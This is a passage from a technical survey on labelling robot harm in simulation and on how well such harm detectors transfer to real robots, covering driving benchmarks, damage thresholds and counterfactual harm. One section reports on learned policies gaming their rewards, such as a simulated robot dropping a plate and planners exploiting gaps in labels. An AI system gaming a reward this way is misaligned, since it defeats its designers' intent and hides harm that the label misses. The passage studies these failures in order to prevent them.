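Even after these corrections, replaying the same trajectory on the real robot sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. Unlike the deterministic simulator, a real robot that repeats the same commands may cause harm in one run and not in another.

### Crashes staged in a video game

A simulator can model every collision correctly and still produce misleading labels if its characters behave strangely. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2019) encountered this problem in *Crash to Not Crash*. They used the video game Grand Theft Auto V to train a reporter to judge, from a car's front camera, whether a particular vehicle would hit the car within 1.8 seconds.

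The researchers used a software library to access the game's internal functions. Their program drove the player's car along its lane at a constant speed. At random moments, it picked a nearby vehicle and made it drive out of control, which usually ended in a crash because the player's car took no evasive action. When the game reported a collision, the program saved the previous 20 screenshots, taken a tenth of a second apart. It gave the label 1 to the vehicle that hit the player's car and 0 to all other vehicles. Running the program for 72 hours on one computer produced 7,720 crash scenes and 3,661 scenes without a crash.

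These fixed-horizon labels are correct for the game. But some of the vehicles labelled dangerous were following their lanes normally at the time and swerved only later, for reasons unrelated to how people drive. A reporter trained on such scenes learns to associate danger with ordinary driving.

To correct the labels, Kim and colleagues read out each vehicle's position, heading, speed, acceleration and turning rate. They then predicted its path by assuming that it would keep turning at the same rate $\omega$ and accelerating at the same rate $a$. After a time $T$, the heading $\theta$ and speed $v$ are

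$$\theta(t+T) = \theta(t) + \omega T, \qquad v(t+T) = v(t) + aT,$$

and the position follows from adding up the motion along the way. The new label was 1 only if the predicted path crossed that of the player's car. In effect, they replaced the game's driving policy with a simpler one in which every driver carries on as before. They judged the original labels partly by what a human driver would expect from the scene, a standard that could favour a human-simulating reporter.

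The researchers tested the reporters on real dashcam videos from YouTube. They measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that a reporter scores a randomly chosen dangerous vehicle higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training data | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Real videos, best model | 0.877 |
| Real videos, same image network as below | 0.873 |
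| Game, raw labels | 0.909 |
| Game, corrected labels | 0.915 |

The best model trained on real videos used only the size of each vehicle's outline in the image. The image network could use much more information, but it overfitted the 61 crashes and 50 other scenes it was trained on. With thousands of crashes from the game, it learned subtler cues. For instance, its estimate of danger rose when Kim and colleagues turned a simulated vehicle's front wheels towards the player's car. The advantage was clearest well before a crash. Between 1.6 and 1.8 seconds ahead, the reporter trained on the game, with corrected labels and an extra step that made real images look more like the game's, missed 18.5 per cent fewer dangerous vehicles at the same false-alarm rate.

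Correcting the labels accounts for less than a fifth of the improvement over the best model trained on real videos, and the rest came from using the game data. The test used only another 61 crashes and 50 other scenes. If each scene counts as one independent example, a score near 0.9 has a standard error of roughly 0.03, more than four times the gain from the correction. Testing both reporters on the same videos makes the comparison somewhat more precise than that, but Kim and colleagues give no margin of error.

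The small gain doesn't prove that the raw labels were nearly right, because the correction introduces errors of its own. It predicts a path from constant turning and acceleration, but real drivers brake, straighten up and change their minds. New labels also can't add crashes caused by a sudden stop, which are common on real roads and appear in the test videos but never occurred in the game scenes.

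## How well do these reporters work outside the simulator?

A harm reporter that is accurate in simulation can still be wrong on a real robot, even if the label rule is sound and the physics engine computed every force correctly. Three things change when the reporter moves from the simulator to a real robot.

Objects look and move differently outside the simulator. Real cardboard has glare, creases and print that the rendered cereal box lacked, so the same state produces a different image. A real shelf has its own friction and a real arm lags behind its commands, so a push that stopped short of the bottle in simulation may reach it. Harm is also much rarer, because engineers deliberately fill training sets with failures, but nobody would deploy a robot that failed that often.

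Most published tests change appearance and motion at the same time, so it is rarely clear which change caused a drop in accuracy. In many, half the examples are failures, so they can't show how well the reporters work when failures are rare.

### Simulated failures, real recordings

The simplest test is to train a reporter on simulated runs and score it on recordings of real ones. In *I-FailSense*, Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) did this with a vision-language model, which takes images and text. They adjusted the model on simulated runs, then attached three small classifiers to its inner layers and combined their votes with the model's. They created failures by pairing videos with instructions the robot hadn't followed, say a video of a robot lifting a red block with the instruction to lift the blue one. The labels therefore involved no contact forces, and the test mainly shows how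 well visual understanding transfers.

With two camera views, the reporter was right 88 per cent of the time on new simulated runs. The table shows its results on 276 real recordings, half of them mismatched, for each set of classifier training data. The last column is calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

| Training data for the classifiers | Accuracy | Correct runs accepted | Mismatched runs flagged |
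|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 62% | 32% | 92% |
| Simulated and real | 68% | 51% | 86% |
| Real | 74% | 70% | 79% |

Without real training data, the reporter flagged two thirds of the correct runs. This assumes the paper's definition of a positive example as a success. The paper's discussion of the real recordings instead describes the weakness as missed failures, which would swap the last two columns. On runs from a second simulator, the reporter detected 89 per cent of failures. A tendency to flag almost everything might also explain part of this result, because all 400 test examples were failures and a reporter that flagged every run would have scored 100 per cent.

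Retraining the classifiers on about 6,000 real examples helped, and leaving the simulated examples out of the retraining helped more. All three versions started with training in simulation, so the comparison doesn't show whether that stage was useful. A general-purpose model with about twice as many parameters and no training on robot failures scored 75 per cent.

*Guardian* provides a cleaner comparison, with one vision-language model and four choices of training data. Its simulated failures came from scripts that, for example, kept the gripper open or made it miss the object. For its real failures, the researchers took recordings of successful runs and attached a wrong instruction or a false final image. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on simulated runs and on three sets of real runs.

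| Training data | Simulated | RoboFail (real) | UR5-Fail (real) | RoboVQA (real) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 65 | 73 | 75 |
| Simulated failures | 82 | 69 | 72 | 66 |
| Real failures | 65 | 71 | 68 | 77 |
| Both | 85 | 78 | 83 | 85 |

Training on simulated failures alone added 17 points in simulation but slightly lowered the average over the three real sets, from 71 to 69. Training on real failures alone raised that average only to 72, while training on both raised it to 82. Part of that gain probably came from having more data, since the mixture had about 31,000 examples, 18,000 simulated and 13,000 real. The two sources also complement each other, because the simulated data included physical mistakes, such as a missed grasp, that the real data lacked, while the real data provided real images.

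*Guardian* also used the model to check a real arm's work and have the arm try again when the model detected a failure. Without a checker, the arm completed 34 of 60 ordinary runs and 9 of 60 runs in which people moved or swapped objects during the task. With the untrained model as checker, it completed 28 ordinary runs and 25 disturbed ones, and with the trained model, 44 and 38. The untrained model's poor judgement made ordinary runs worse, so a harm reporter's false alarms can reduce a robot's success rate.

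### From simulator to hardware

In *CAD2RL*, Sadeghi and Levine (2016) used simulated collisions to train a small drone to fly indoors with a single camera and no real training images. They divided the camera's view into 1,681 directions. In the first stage, the simulator cast a 1-metre ray in each direction and labelled the direction as blocked if the ray hit something. In the second, the simulated drone tried each direction for a few steps, and its distance from obstacles determined that direction's score. The real drone had some collisions but did better than the alternatives tested in the paper.

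The corridor simulator randomised textures, lighting and furniture, so the network couldn't use a particular wallpaper as a cue and had to learn from the geometry. Engineers can randomise friction and mass in the same way, but the reporter then averages over all the settings. If a given push tips the bottle in half of the simulated friction settings, the reporter's best output is 0.5, even though the real shelf has only one friction, at which the push either tips the bottle or doesn't.

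*Failure Forecasting Boosts Robustness of Sim2Real Rhythmic Insertion Policies* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the most direct transfer of a failure reporter from simulation to a real robot. The robot had to fit a wrench over a nut with 1 to 2 millimetres to spare. The researchers ran 10,000 simulated attempts and recorded whether and when each succeeded. They trained the reporter on these labels to estimate the chance of success from the recent positions of the wrench relative to the nut. If the chance fell too low, the robot lifted the wrench and tried again. The simulator supplied exact positions, to which the researchers added random errors of up to 2 millimetres and 10 degrees. On the real robot, a camera-based tracker estimated the positions, and the reporter ran without retraining.

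The table combines 50 real trials for each of three nut sizes. The clock rule ignores the wrench and retries once an attempt has lasted so long that few attempts of that length succeeded in simulation.

| | Successful insertions, out of 150 | Successful trials that included a retry |
|---|---|---|
| No reporter | 139 | – |
| Clock rule | 145 | 18% |
| Learned reporter | 148 | 8% |

The reporter clearly still worked on hardware, but most of the improvement came from retrying at all, and the clock rule achieved only three fewer successful insertions. A retry during a successful trial could have been a false alarm or could have prevented a failure, so these figures don't measure the reporter's accuracy on hardware. A missed insertion is also much less serious than harm.

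Liu and colleagues tested a change in motion separately, by increasing the friction between wrench and nut in simulation. For the largest nut, the success rate fell from 93 to 88 per cent without a reporter and from 97.5 to 94 per cent with one. Another version of the reporter predicted whether the robot would succeed within the next 30 control steps. They couldn't transfer it directly to the real robot, because its control steps had a different length.

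The narrow input probably helped. An earlier controller that used the arm's position in the room succeeded with the largest nut 83 per cent of the time in simulation but only 30 per cent on the real robot. One that used only the wrench's position relative to the nut succeeded 93 per cent of the time in simulation and 94 per cent on the real robot. These figures are for controllers, but a reporter also has little use for the position of the table. *Agile But Safe* similarly narrows the input to 11 obstacle distances. The risk is that the chosen quantities may not reflect a harm, as when a reporter that receives only the positions of the wrench and nut can't detect that the nut has cracked.

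*SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a predictor and a small decision network. The predictor takes camera images, joint readings and the robot's next planned action. It outputs the probability of a hazard and the expected time until it occurs, separately for hazards to the robot's body, such as a collision, and hazards to an object, such as a drop. The decision network takes these outputs and the joint positions, then lets the robot continue, saves its current posture, or returns it to a saved one. In simulation, programs computed the hazard labels from privileged state, such as contacts.

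For the real robot, Lou and colleagues retrained the predictor on labelled real images but left the decision network unchanged. Over 75 runs of folding cloth, stacking cups and putting a toy in a drawer, hazards fell by about 78 per cent, compared with roughly 70 per cent in simulation, with no loss of task success. This is good evidence that the decision network transferred, but little evidence about whether the predictor would have, because Lou and colleagues didn't test it without real labels.

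Retraining on hand-labelled images could also undo the main advantage of simulator labels. Annotators can't see the bottle behind the box, so they would label a push that crushes it as safe. With enough such labels, the reporter would learn to ignore any faint trace of the force it had found in the joint readings. Real data is safer if its labels come from a sensor, or if engineers use it without labels to adapt the reporter to real images, as in *Crash to Not Crash*.

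### When harm is rare

Suppose a reporter catches 90 per cent of harms and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of harmless scenes. The table applies these rates to 100,000 scenes.

| | Simulation, 30% harmful | Real use, 0.1% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful scenes | 30,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 27,000 | 90 |
| False alarms | 3,500 | 4,995 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 89% | 1.8% |

The reporter is equally good in both columns, which differ only in the base rate, the share of scenes in which harm occurs. A robot that consulted this reporter once a second would get about three false alarms a minute, and its operators would soon switch the reporter off.

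If the reporter outputs a probability, engineers can correct it for the new base rate. Let $\pi$ be the base rate and $q$ the probability of harm given the observation $o$. Bayes' rule, written in odds, is

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p(o \mid \text{harm})}{p(o \mid \text{no harm})} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

The first factor on the right measures how much more often harmful scenes produce this observation than harmless ones do. If that factor is the same in simulation and reality, only the second needs replacing:

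$$\frac{q_{\text{real}}}{1-q_{\text{real}}} = \frac{q_{\text{sim}}}{1-q_{\text{sim}}} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{real}}/(1-\pi_{\text{real}})}{\pi_{\text{sim}}/(1-\pi_{\text{sim}})}.$$

With base rates of 30 and 0.1 per cent, the correction divides the odds by about 428. An output of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, which the correction reduces to roughly 0.02 to 1, or a 2 per cent chance of harm. The reporter has to output 0.998 before harm is as likely as not.

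The correction makes the number accurate but doesn't change how the reporter ranks the scenes, so the reporter gets no better at telling harm from safety. Its false-alarm rate has to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.09 per cent for half of its alarms to be right while it still catches 90 per cent of harms.

The formula also assumes that real scenes, both harmful and harmless, look like their simulated counterparts, which is often false. If the simulated shelves were tidy and the real ones are crowded, many harmless pushes will look dangerous to the reporter and the false-alarm rate will rise. Simulated harms may also have different causes from real ones, as with the missing sudden stops in *Crash to Not Crash*. The real base rate is also hard to measure. If a robot completes $n$ independent pushes without harm, the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate is about $3/n$, so even after 3,000 harmless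 pushes the limit is about 0.1 per cent.

Published test sets rarely resemble ordinary use. *SAFE* (2025) describes a failure detector that reads the internal features of a vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions into robot movements. The researchers trained and tested some detectors in simulation and others on a real arm. They never trained a detector in one setting and tested it in the other, and they list this transfer as an open question. For the real tests, they collected 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks. They scored the detectors by the area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on how often failures occur. This score is fair for comparing detectors, but it doesn't show how many alarms would be false in ordinary use.

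The best version of I-FailSense in the table above flagged 79 per cent of mismatched runs and 30 per cent of correct ones. At those rates, if 5 per cent of a robot's runs went wrong, only about 12 per cent of the alarms would be right.

### Refusing unfamiliar inputs

A reporter's output is unreliable in situations unlike anything in its training data. The problem is worse for a reporter on a world model, because the model may wrongly predict a safe outcome. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) show this with a toy car in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. Their training data contained no drives into a certain forbidden area. In the world model's prediction of such a drive, the car jumped from the forbidden area to a safe place, so a reporter that scored the prediction would find no harm.

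Their remedy is to detect when the world model's predictions are unreliable. They train five or ten small networks to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. The networks disagree more where training data was scarce. Each network also estimates how much random variation to expect, and the method counts only the disagreement beyond that. If this disagreement exceeds a threshold, the safety filter treats the predicted situation like a labelled failure and steers the robot away in advance.

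Seo and colleagues set the threshold with conformal calibration on familiar runs held out from training. This limits how often the method flags a familiar run as unfamiliar, but it doesn't guarantee how many real dangers the method detects.

In one test, the toy car's training data consisted of 1,000 safe drives and no failures. The finished filter still recognised 95 per cent of the unsafe states and 93 per cent of the safe ones, but raising its threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states it recognised to 43 per cent. In another test, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. It failed in 41 per cent of runs without a filter, 30 per cent with a filter trained only on labelled failures, and 20 per cent with one that also avoided unfamiliar situations. However, this last filter intervened about five times as often as the one trained only on labelled failures,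 and left 8 per cent of runs unfinished, compared with 1 per cent.

Seo and colleagues also tested the method on a real robot arm that played Jenga, where it reduced the number of collapsed towers. The world model for that test learned from 720 real runs, including 90 failures, so this isn't evidence of transfer from a simulator. If a reporter were trained in simulation and its threshold calibrated on simulated runs, almost every real image might count as unfamiliar, and the robot would not move. Engineers could recalibrate on ordinary real runs, which need no harm labels, but the threshold might then be too high for the reporter to detect much.

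Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLA-FAIL* that unfamiliar situations are often harmless. Their detector combines a measure of unfamiliarity with a check on whether the robot's successive plans agree, and it needs no examples of failure. They tested it on six real tasks, with about 80 runs for each control model. On a task with cups, the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, was 0.93 with one control model and 0.63 with another. This measure depends partly on how often each robot failed, so differences in detection don't explain the whole gap.

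The reverse problem is more serious for hidden harm. An image of a cereal box in its proper place looks familiar whether or not a bottle is being crushed behind it. A change in the base rate also doesn't make any single scene look unusual.

### Scoring a reporter on a real robot

Hardware tests have no privileged state to supply the true labels, so researchers count what they can observe, such as successful insertions, collisions or visible breakages. These outcomes depend on the controller and the recovery procedure as well as on the reporter.

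A safety filter's alarms are also hard to check, because once the filter stops the arm, nobody finds out whether the bottle would have broken. Seo and colleagues partly avoided this problem by replaying 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the Jenga tower without a filter, so they could reasonably credit the filter when the tower stayed up. But a filter that froze the robot every time would have scored perfectly, so such a test also needs sequences that ended safely.

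A more informative test would let the reporter run silently and the robot carry on while sensors in the scene recorded what happened. For the shelf, an engineer could put a force sensor inside a sturdy dummy bottle and hide the bottle behind the box. The sensor would supply the label for the 20-newton rule, and the reporter would still receive only the camera image and joint readings. Researchers in the earlier experiments used similar equipment for other purposes, including an infrared camera for the wax, motion capture for the struck blocks and a force sensor under a robot's finger.

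The dummy has to match the real bottle's contact stiffness. By the spring formula in the previous section, a contact with a quarter of the stiffness halves the peak force of a tap, so a padded dummy would make hard taps look harmless. If the bottle is visible, the dummy also has to look like glass, because the reporter might otherwise respond to the plastic.

Because nothing breaks, engineers can stage as many failures as they need. They can stage other harms safely too, using a mannequin in place of a patient or water in place of wine. Without staging, a robot that causes harm in 0.1 per cent of pushes would need about 50,000 pushes to produce 50 harms. If an engineer stages 50 crushed bottles instead and the reporter catches 45, the true catch rate is probably between 79 and 96 per cent.

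The false-alarm rate has to be measured in ordinary use, not from staged failures. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it is below 0.09 per cent, the reporter would have to handle about 3,300 harmless pushes without raising an alarm. The engineer can then combine the two rates with an estimate of the real base rate, as in the table above, to predict how many alarms will be right. The prediction holds only if the staged harms resemble those that occur naturally.

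### When the test repeats the rule

*Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows how computing the missing labels from recorded positions, without sensors, can go wrong. The researchers developed a score for how close a completed drive came to an accident and compared it with existing methods on two sets of simulated drives. One set came with recorded collisions, but the other had no collision labels, so they counted a collision whenever the boxes around two vehicles overlapped.

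The table gives the area under the curve for four methods.

| Method | Recorded collisions | Collisions by the overlap rule |
|---|---|---|
| Learned method with time to overlap among its inputs | 0.662 | 0.990 |
| Learned model of normal spacing between vehicles | 0.567 | 0.817 |
| Fixed rules for safe distances | 0.529 | 0.662 |
| Luo and colleagues' score | 0.793 | 0.827 |

The near-perfect 0.990 is misleading because the method receives the time until the boxes overlap, and the label records whether they overlap. The method only has to repeat part of its input, and Luo and colleagues mark the result as circular. Circularity may not explain the whole rise from 0.662, because the two columns come from different drives and the spacing model also improved by 0.25 without using the overlap rule.

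Luo and colleagues' own score deserves some of the same caution, because the same overlap test produced its training target, even though the score doesn't take the time to overlap as an input. They therefore base their claims about collisions on the first column.

The overlap rule also makes mistakes. It checks the boxes only at separate moments, so it can miss a brief contact. In one drive with a recorded collision at 4.0 seconds, a score based directly on the rule stayed at zero in all 41 frames. If the rule had supplied the labels, a correct detection of this collision would have counted as a false alarm.

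The same thing could happen at the shelf. An engineer could track the real box and bottle with extra cameras, rebuild the push in the simulator, and label the real images with the simulated force. If the reporter agrees with these labels, it has learned to reproduce the simulator's calculation from real sensor data, which is useful. But if the simulated contact is four times too stiff, the labels and the reporter will share that error, and only a sensor in the bottle would reveal it.

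## Does harm defined in simulator variables match the harm designers mean?

A reporter can reproduce its label rule perfectly and still miss harm, because the rule may leave out something the designers care about. Balaji and colleagues made the most explicit attempt at a general rule for harm. In their OOPSIEVERSE framework, every object's health starts at 100 and falls as force, heat or liquid damages the object.

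### From force to lost health

At each step, the program reads every contact force on a part of an object. It splits each force into a component along the direction of the part's acceleration and a component at right angles to it, then adds up the sizes of each kind to get $F_\parallel$ and $F_\perp$. A large $F_\parallel$ suggests a blow, because the force is changing the part's motion. A large $F_\perp$ suggests squeezing or steady pressure. The two make up a load,

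$$\varepsilon = \alpha F_\parallel + \beta F_\perp,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how sensitive the object is to blows and to steady pressure. A paper cup, for example, survives a fall better than a squeeze, so its $\beta$ should be the larger of the two. The damage in that step is

$$d = \Lambda \max(\varepsilon - \mathcal{E},\, 0).$$

Loads below the threshold $\mathcal{E}$ cause no damage, and the scale $\Lambda$ sets how much health an object loses for each unit of load above it. With a load of 35, a threshold of 20 and a scale of 2, the object loses $2 \times (35 - 20) = 30$ of its 100 health points, but it would lose none if the threshold were 40.

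The program subtracts damage at every step, so the same load removes 60 points if it lasts two steps. The published formula doesn't include the length of a step, so an engineer who halves the time step doubles the damage from a steady press unless they also halve $\Lambda$. An object's health is the lowest health among its parts, so a chair with one shattered leg has no health left.

The rules for heat and liquid have the same form. An object loses health for each degree outside its temperature limits and for each liquid particle touching it beyond a tolerated number. The laptop in the experiments tolerates 20 particles and loses 5 points per step for each additional one, so 40 particles destroy it in one step.

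### Thresholds set by hand

Someone has to choose these numbers for each object. Balaji and colleagues suggest starting from a similar object's values and adjusting them by trial. The table shows some of their mechanical settings. The last column is $\mathcal{E}/\beta$, the total steady force at which damage begins.

| Object | Threshold $\mathcal{E}$ | Weight on steady force $\beta$ | Damage begins at |
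|---|---|---|---|
| Wineglass | 15 | 0.5 | 30 N |
| Beer bottle | 15 | 0.5 | 30 N |
| Robot | 70 | 1 | 70 N |
| Wine bottle | 50 | 0.5 | 100 N |
| Coffee cup | 150 | 0.5 | 300 N |
| Bag of flour | 150 | 0.1 | 1,500 N |
| Scrubbing brush | 300 | 0.01 | 30,000 N |

Under these settings, a wine bottle withstands more than three times as much pressure as a beer bottle, and a scrubbing brush survives the weight of three tonnes. The brush's value makes sense only as a way to switch off mechanical damage. For the glass and the two bottles, the scale $\Lambda$ is 100, so a load one unit above the threshold destroys the object. Their health is therefore almost a yes-or-no label for whether a load exceeded the threshold.

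The choice matters for the bottle behind the cereal box. Even if the box and the back wall each press on it with 26 newtons, and the shelf board carries its 12-newton weight, the forces add up to 64 newtons and the load is 32 newtons. The wine bottle would lose no health, although the 20-newton rule would label the push as harm. A beer bottle under the same forces would lose all its health. An engineer could settle the choice by crushing a few real bottles on a force gauge, but would have to repeat the test for every fragile object in the house.

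The choice of variable is also open to question. Impulse, unlike peak force, doesn't depend on the simulator's contact stiffness, but it is a poor measure of damage by itself. A finger that rests on the bottle with a force of 1 newton for a minute delivers 60 newton-seconds and does no harm, while the cereal box's tap delivered 0.08. The energy of a blow is a better guide because cracking glass takes energy, and it doesn't depend on stiffness either. The box's tap had 8 millijoules at any stiffness. But an arm can crush something with great force while barely moving, so energy is a poor measure of the harm from steady pressure. Zhang and colleagues recommend limiting the size of the force, its rate of change and its impulse together, with separate limits for fragile surfaces.

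### What the tests measured

Balaji and colleagues used their damage rules to test GR00T, a leading robot model from NVIDIA, without retraining it for the tasks.

| Task | Completed | Completed without damage |
|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave door | 92% | 4% |
| Turn on a stove | 88% | 8% |
| Light a wood fire | 60% | 0% |
| Move an object from counter to microwave | 20% | 20% |

A run counted as damaging if any object lost any health. In other tests, the same researchers allowed a loss of up to 5 points. The stricter rule probably doesn't explain the microwave result, because average health in those runs was only 34. But the result depends on the hand-set thresholds, and it doesn't show whether a person would have called the microwave or the robot damaged.

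A test on a real robot arm provides better evidence. One policy learned from demonstrations by operators who couldn't see the health values. A second learned from a larger set from which the researchers had removed every demonstration in which an object's health fell below 95. Each policy made ten attempts to shelve a cereal box and ten to pour water near a laptop. The first behaved unsafely in 15 of its 20 trials and the second in 3. The second also completed slightly more tasks.

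The filter used only simulated damage, while people judged the trials by eye, so the damage rules must capture part of what people call harm. But the trial compared policies, and no reporter had to judge whether harm was happening in a particular run. The trial also covered only kinds of harm that the simulator had a variable for.

### Harm that has no variable

OOPSIEVERSE runs on two simulators, and only one of them, OmniGibson, models heat and liquid. In the other, RoboCasa, a robot can tip a full cup over a laptop and the simulator will record at most the impact of the cup. None of the published settings covers a person, and even in OmniGibson they give liquid limits only for the robot, a camera and the laptop, so a soaked bag of flour apparently loses no health.

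A reporter trained on such labels learns to classify these cases as safe rather than unknown. For example, if the training runs include soaked bags of flour labeled 0, the reporter learns that soaking flour is safe.

The omission becomes more serious when a planner searches for actions with a good label, because the search can increase the harm that the label misses. Suppose a planner can clear a table in 1,000 ways. The 50 fastest knock over and break a glass, which the label records. The next 10 fastest swing a full cup over the laptop and spill water on it, which the label doesn't record. A plan picked at random wets the laptop 1 per cent of the time. A planner that chooses the fastest plan breaks a glass but leaves the laptop dry. A planner that chooses the fastest plan with no recorded damage wets the laptop every time.

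A safety filter that only vetoes plans exerts less of this pressure because it doesn't search for plans that will pass. But a policy trained with the filter on will itself search for such plans.

Researchers call this reward hacking. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites Skalse and colleagues, who define a reward as hackable if optimising it can reduce the true reward. It also cites a catalogue of dozens of real cases.

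Balaji and colleagues trained a simulated robot to place a plate on a counter, with a reward for reducing the plate's distance from its target and a bonus for success. The robot learned to drop the plate, which was the quickest way to get it down. Almost none of its runs were safe, but more than 80 per cent were when the researchers subtracted damage from the reward. In a similar case, a simulated robot learned to push hard against the wheelchair that could not tip.

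The simulator variables can also leave out future events. *CaRL* (2025) describes driving planners trained on short scenes from nuPlan, a driving benchmark. The planners could complete the route before a scene ended, and they learned to drive aggressively to make quick progress and put less emphasis on avoiding collisions. The paper discusses this behavior in connection with a bonus for surviving the scene.

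A faulty variable can have the same effect as a missing one. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) added a deliberate fault to a simulated four-legged walker. Whenever the walker ran fast enough while its total contact force exceeded 400, it received a false bonus of ten times that force. Random movements would rarely meet both conditions, but a standard learning method still ended up with a lower true score than it did without the bonus.

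In all these cases a policy exploited a reward that engineers had written, not the output of a learned harm reporter. A planner that optimises against a reporter could exploit the same omissions, plus any errors the reporter added.

### Crashes that are not the car's fault

Engineers sometimes leave harm out on purpose. nuPlan (2023), which replays recorded traffic around a simulated car, registers a collision whenever the car's outline overlaps another outline. According to its documentation, it then sorts collisions by fault.

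| Collision | Counts against the car |
|---|---|
| The car hits something stationary | Yes |
| The car's front hits a moving road user | Yes |
| Side contact while the car straddles lanes | Yes |
| Side contact while the car is within one lane | No |
| A moving road user hits the car from behind | No |
| Any contact while the car is stopped | No |

The collision score is 0 if the car is at fault for hitting a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, 0.5 if it hits one object such as a traffic cone, and 1 otherwise. The rest of the car's result is multiplied by this score, so a collision score of 0 makes the total 0. A car rammed from behind by a lorry scores 1. The program also computes how much speed the car loses in an at-fault collision, but the score doesn't use this, so a car at fault scores 0 whether it brushes a cyclist or runs one over.

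The convention is reasonable because most of the simulated traffic can't react. If the car being tested drives more slowly than the human driver did in the recording, the car behind will hit it, as Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) explain in *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*. nuPlan can also simulate vehicles that react, but pedestrians and cyclists still follow the recording because their behaviour is hard to model, according to Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) in *Towards learning-based planning*.

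*AETHER* (2026), a testbed for driving systems, ran four planners from the same starting points, first in replayed traffic and then in traffic that reacted. With reactive traffic, collisions that were not the car's fault fell by 0.28 per run, while at-fault collisions hardly changed. Of the 200 not-at-fault collisions with vehicles in replayed traffic, 98 per cent were rear-end collisions. The car had braked hard beforehand in only 6 per cent, so abrupt driving doesn't explain them. When planners are compared in replayed traffic, the fault rule therefore mostly removes crashes that the simulation caused.

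The same rule of counting only at-fault collisions is misleading for a harm reporter. A crash can injure a passenger's neck no matter who caused it, and a warning two seconds before a lorry hits could still allow the car to tighten the seat belts. A reporter trained on at-fault labels learns to treat that scene as safe if the lorry driver is to blame. Hydra-MDP's collision head learned from at-fault labels.

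The rule also rewards standing still. Sima and colleagues tested a fallback that replaced Hydra-MDP's uncertain plans with stock trajectories. In one version, the progress score fell from 86.5 to 10.4, while the collision score rose from 98.4 to 99.7. Only the progress score showed that the car was barely moving, and the collision score can't show how many drivers would have hit it from behind. *Reachability-based Trajectory Design via Exact Formulation of Implicit Neural Signed Distance Functions* (2024) uses an even simpler rule, under which a stopped vehicle is never at fault, but acknowledges that stopping may be unsafe.

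A planner can inherit the benchmark's blind spot by using similar scoring rules. An early version of Dauner and colleagues' planner won the 2023 nuPlan challenge. The planner generates 15 candidate paths and scores them with nearly the same rules as the benchmark. Like the benchmark, it deducts no collision points for a path that ends in a rear-end collision.

The rule can also assign fault to the car unfairly. The recordings contain only what the original car's sensors detected, so a vehicle can suddenly appear just ahead of the simulated car. If the simulated car hits it, the rule counts the collision as the simulated car's fault.

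Other projects treat fault differently. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) follows nuPlan's categories but always blames the car for contact with a pedestrian or cyclist. *CaRL* ends a training run at any collision, whoever caused it. An engineer training a harm reporter can avoid choosing between these definitions by saving the collision, the fault category and the lost speed as separate labels. The reporter can learn the collision label, and a planner can still use the fault category.

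### Force, pain and injury

ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, sets a maximum force and a maximum pressure for robot contact with each region of the body. For steady contact, the force limit is 65 newtons on the face, 130 on the forehead and 140 on the hands and fingers. A brief impact may reach twice the steady limit on most of the body, but the specification gives no such allowance for the head. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the safety standard for industrial robot applications, incorporated this material.

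The force limits come from a review of earlier research, and the pressure limits come from experiments at the University of Mainz, in which researchers pressed on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until the pressure began to hurt. The pressure limits therefore mark the onset of pain, which normally comes well before injury. A reporter trained on them would report discomfort as harm. The designers of a factory robot may want that, but a physiotherapy robot couldn't do its job under such a rule. The limits may also be too high for a child or a frail patient.

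Force alone doesn't determine pain. If a robot presses on someone's forehead with 20 newtons through a padded surface of 20 square centimetres, the pressure is 1 newton per square centimetre. If it applies the same force through a corner of 0.1 square centimetres, the pressure is 200 newtons per square centimetre. That exceeds the forehead's pressure limit of 130 newtons per square centimetre, although the force is less than a sixth of the force limit.

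A simulator can get this wrong even if it computes every force correctly. Most engines apply the contact force at a few points between rigid shapes and don't model how skin and padding spread it, so pressure is another missing variable. An engineer can estimate pressure by dividing the force by an assumed contact area, but the label will depend on the assumption.

Under the OOPSIEVERSE settings, a robot pressing on a person could reduce only the robot's own health, and the robot's threshold for steady force is 70 newtons. A press of 68 newtons on someone's face would exceed the ISO limit, but the program would record no damage.

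### Worse than what?

Suppose the bottle was rolling towards the edge of the shelf when the cereal box pinned it against the wall. The force on the bottle is the same as before and so is the label, but the push saved the bottle. Many philosophers hold that an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. On this view, no rule based only on what happened can identify harm.

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns this view into a formula. Its example is two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60 per cent and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The second cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Both have an 80 per cent survival rate. But half of the patients the second treatment kills would have recovered without it, so it harms 10 per cent of patients, while the first harms nobody.

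The definition compares the action $a$, which led to outcome $y$, with a default action $\bar a$, which would have led to outcome $y^*$. If $U$ measures how well off the person is, the harm is

$$h = E\big[\max\{0,\ U(\bar a, y^*) - U(a, y)\}\big],$$

where the average runs over the outcomes that the default could have produced, given what actually happened. No medical trial can observe both outcomes for the same patient, so researchers need a causal model to estimate one of them. With a deterministic simulator, an engineer can restore the saved state, run the default action and read off $y^*$. The average reduces to a single subtraction, and each label costs one extra run. This may be the best use of privileged state for labelling harm, since no sensor on a real robot could measure what would have happened otherwise.

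The engineer still has to choose the default. Suppose the push that stops the rolling bottle also costs it 30 health points, leaving 70.

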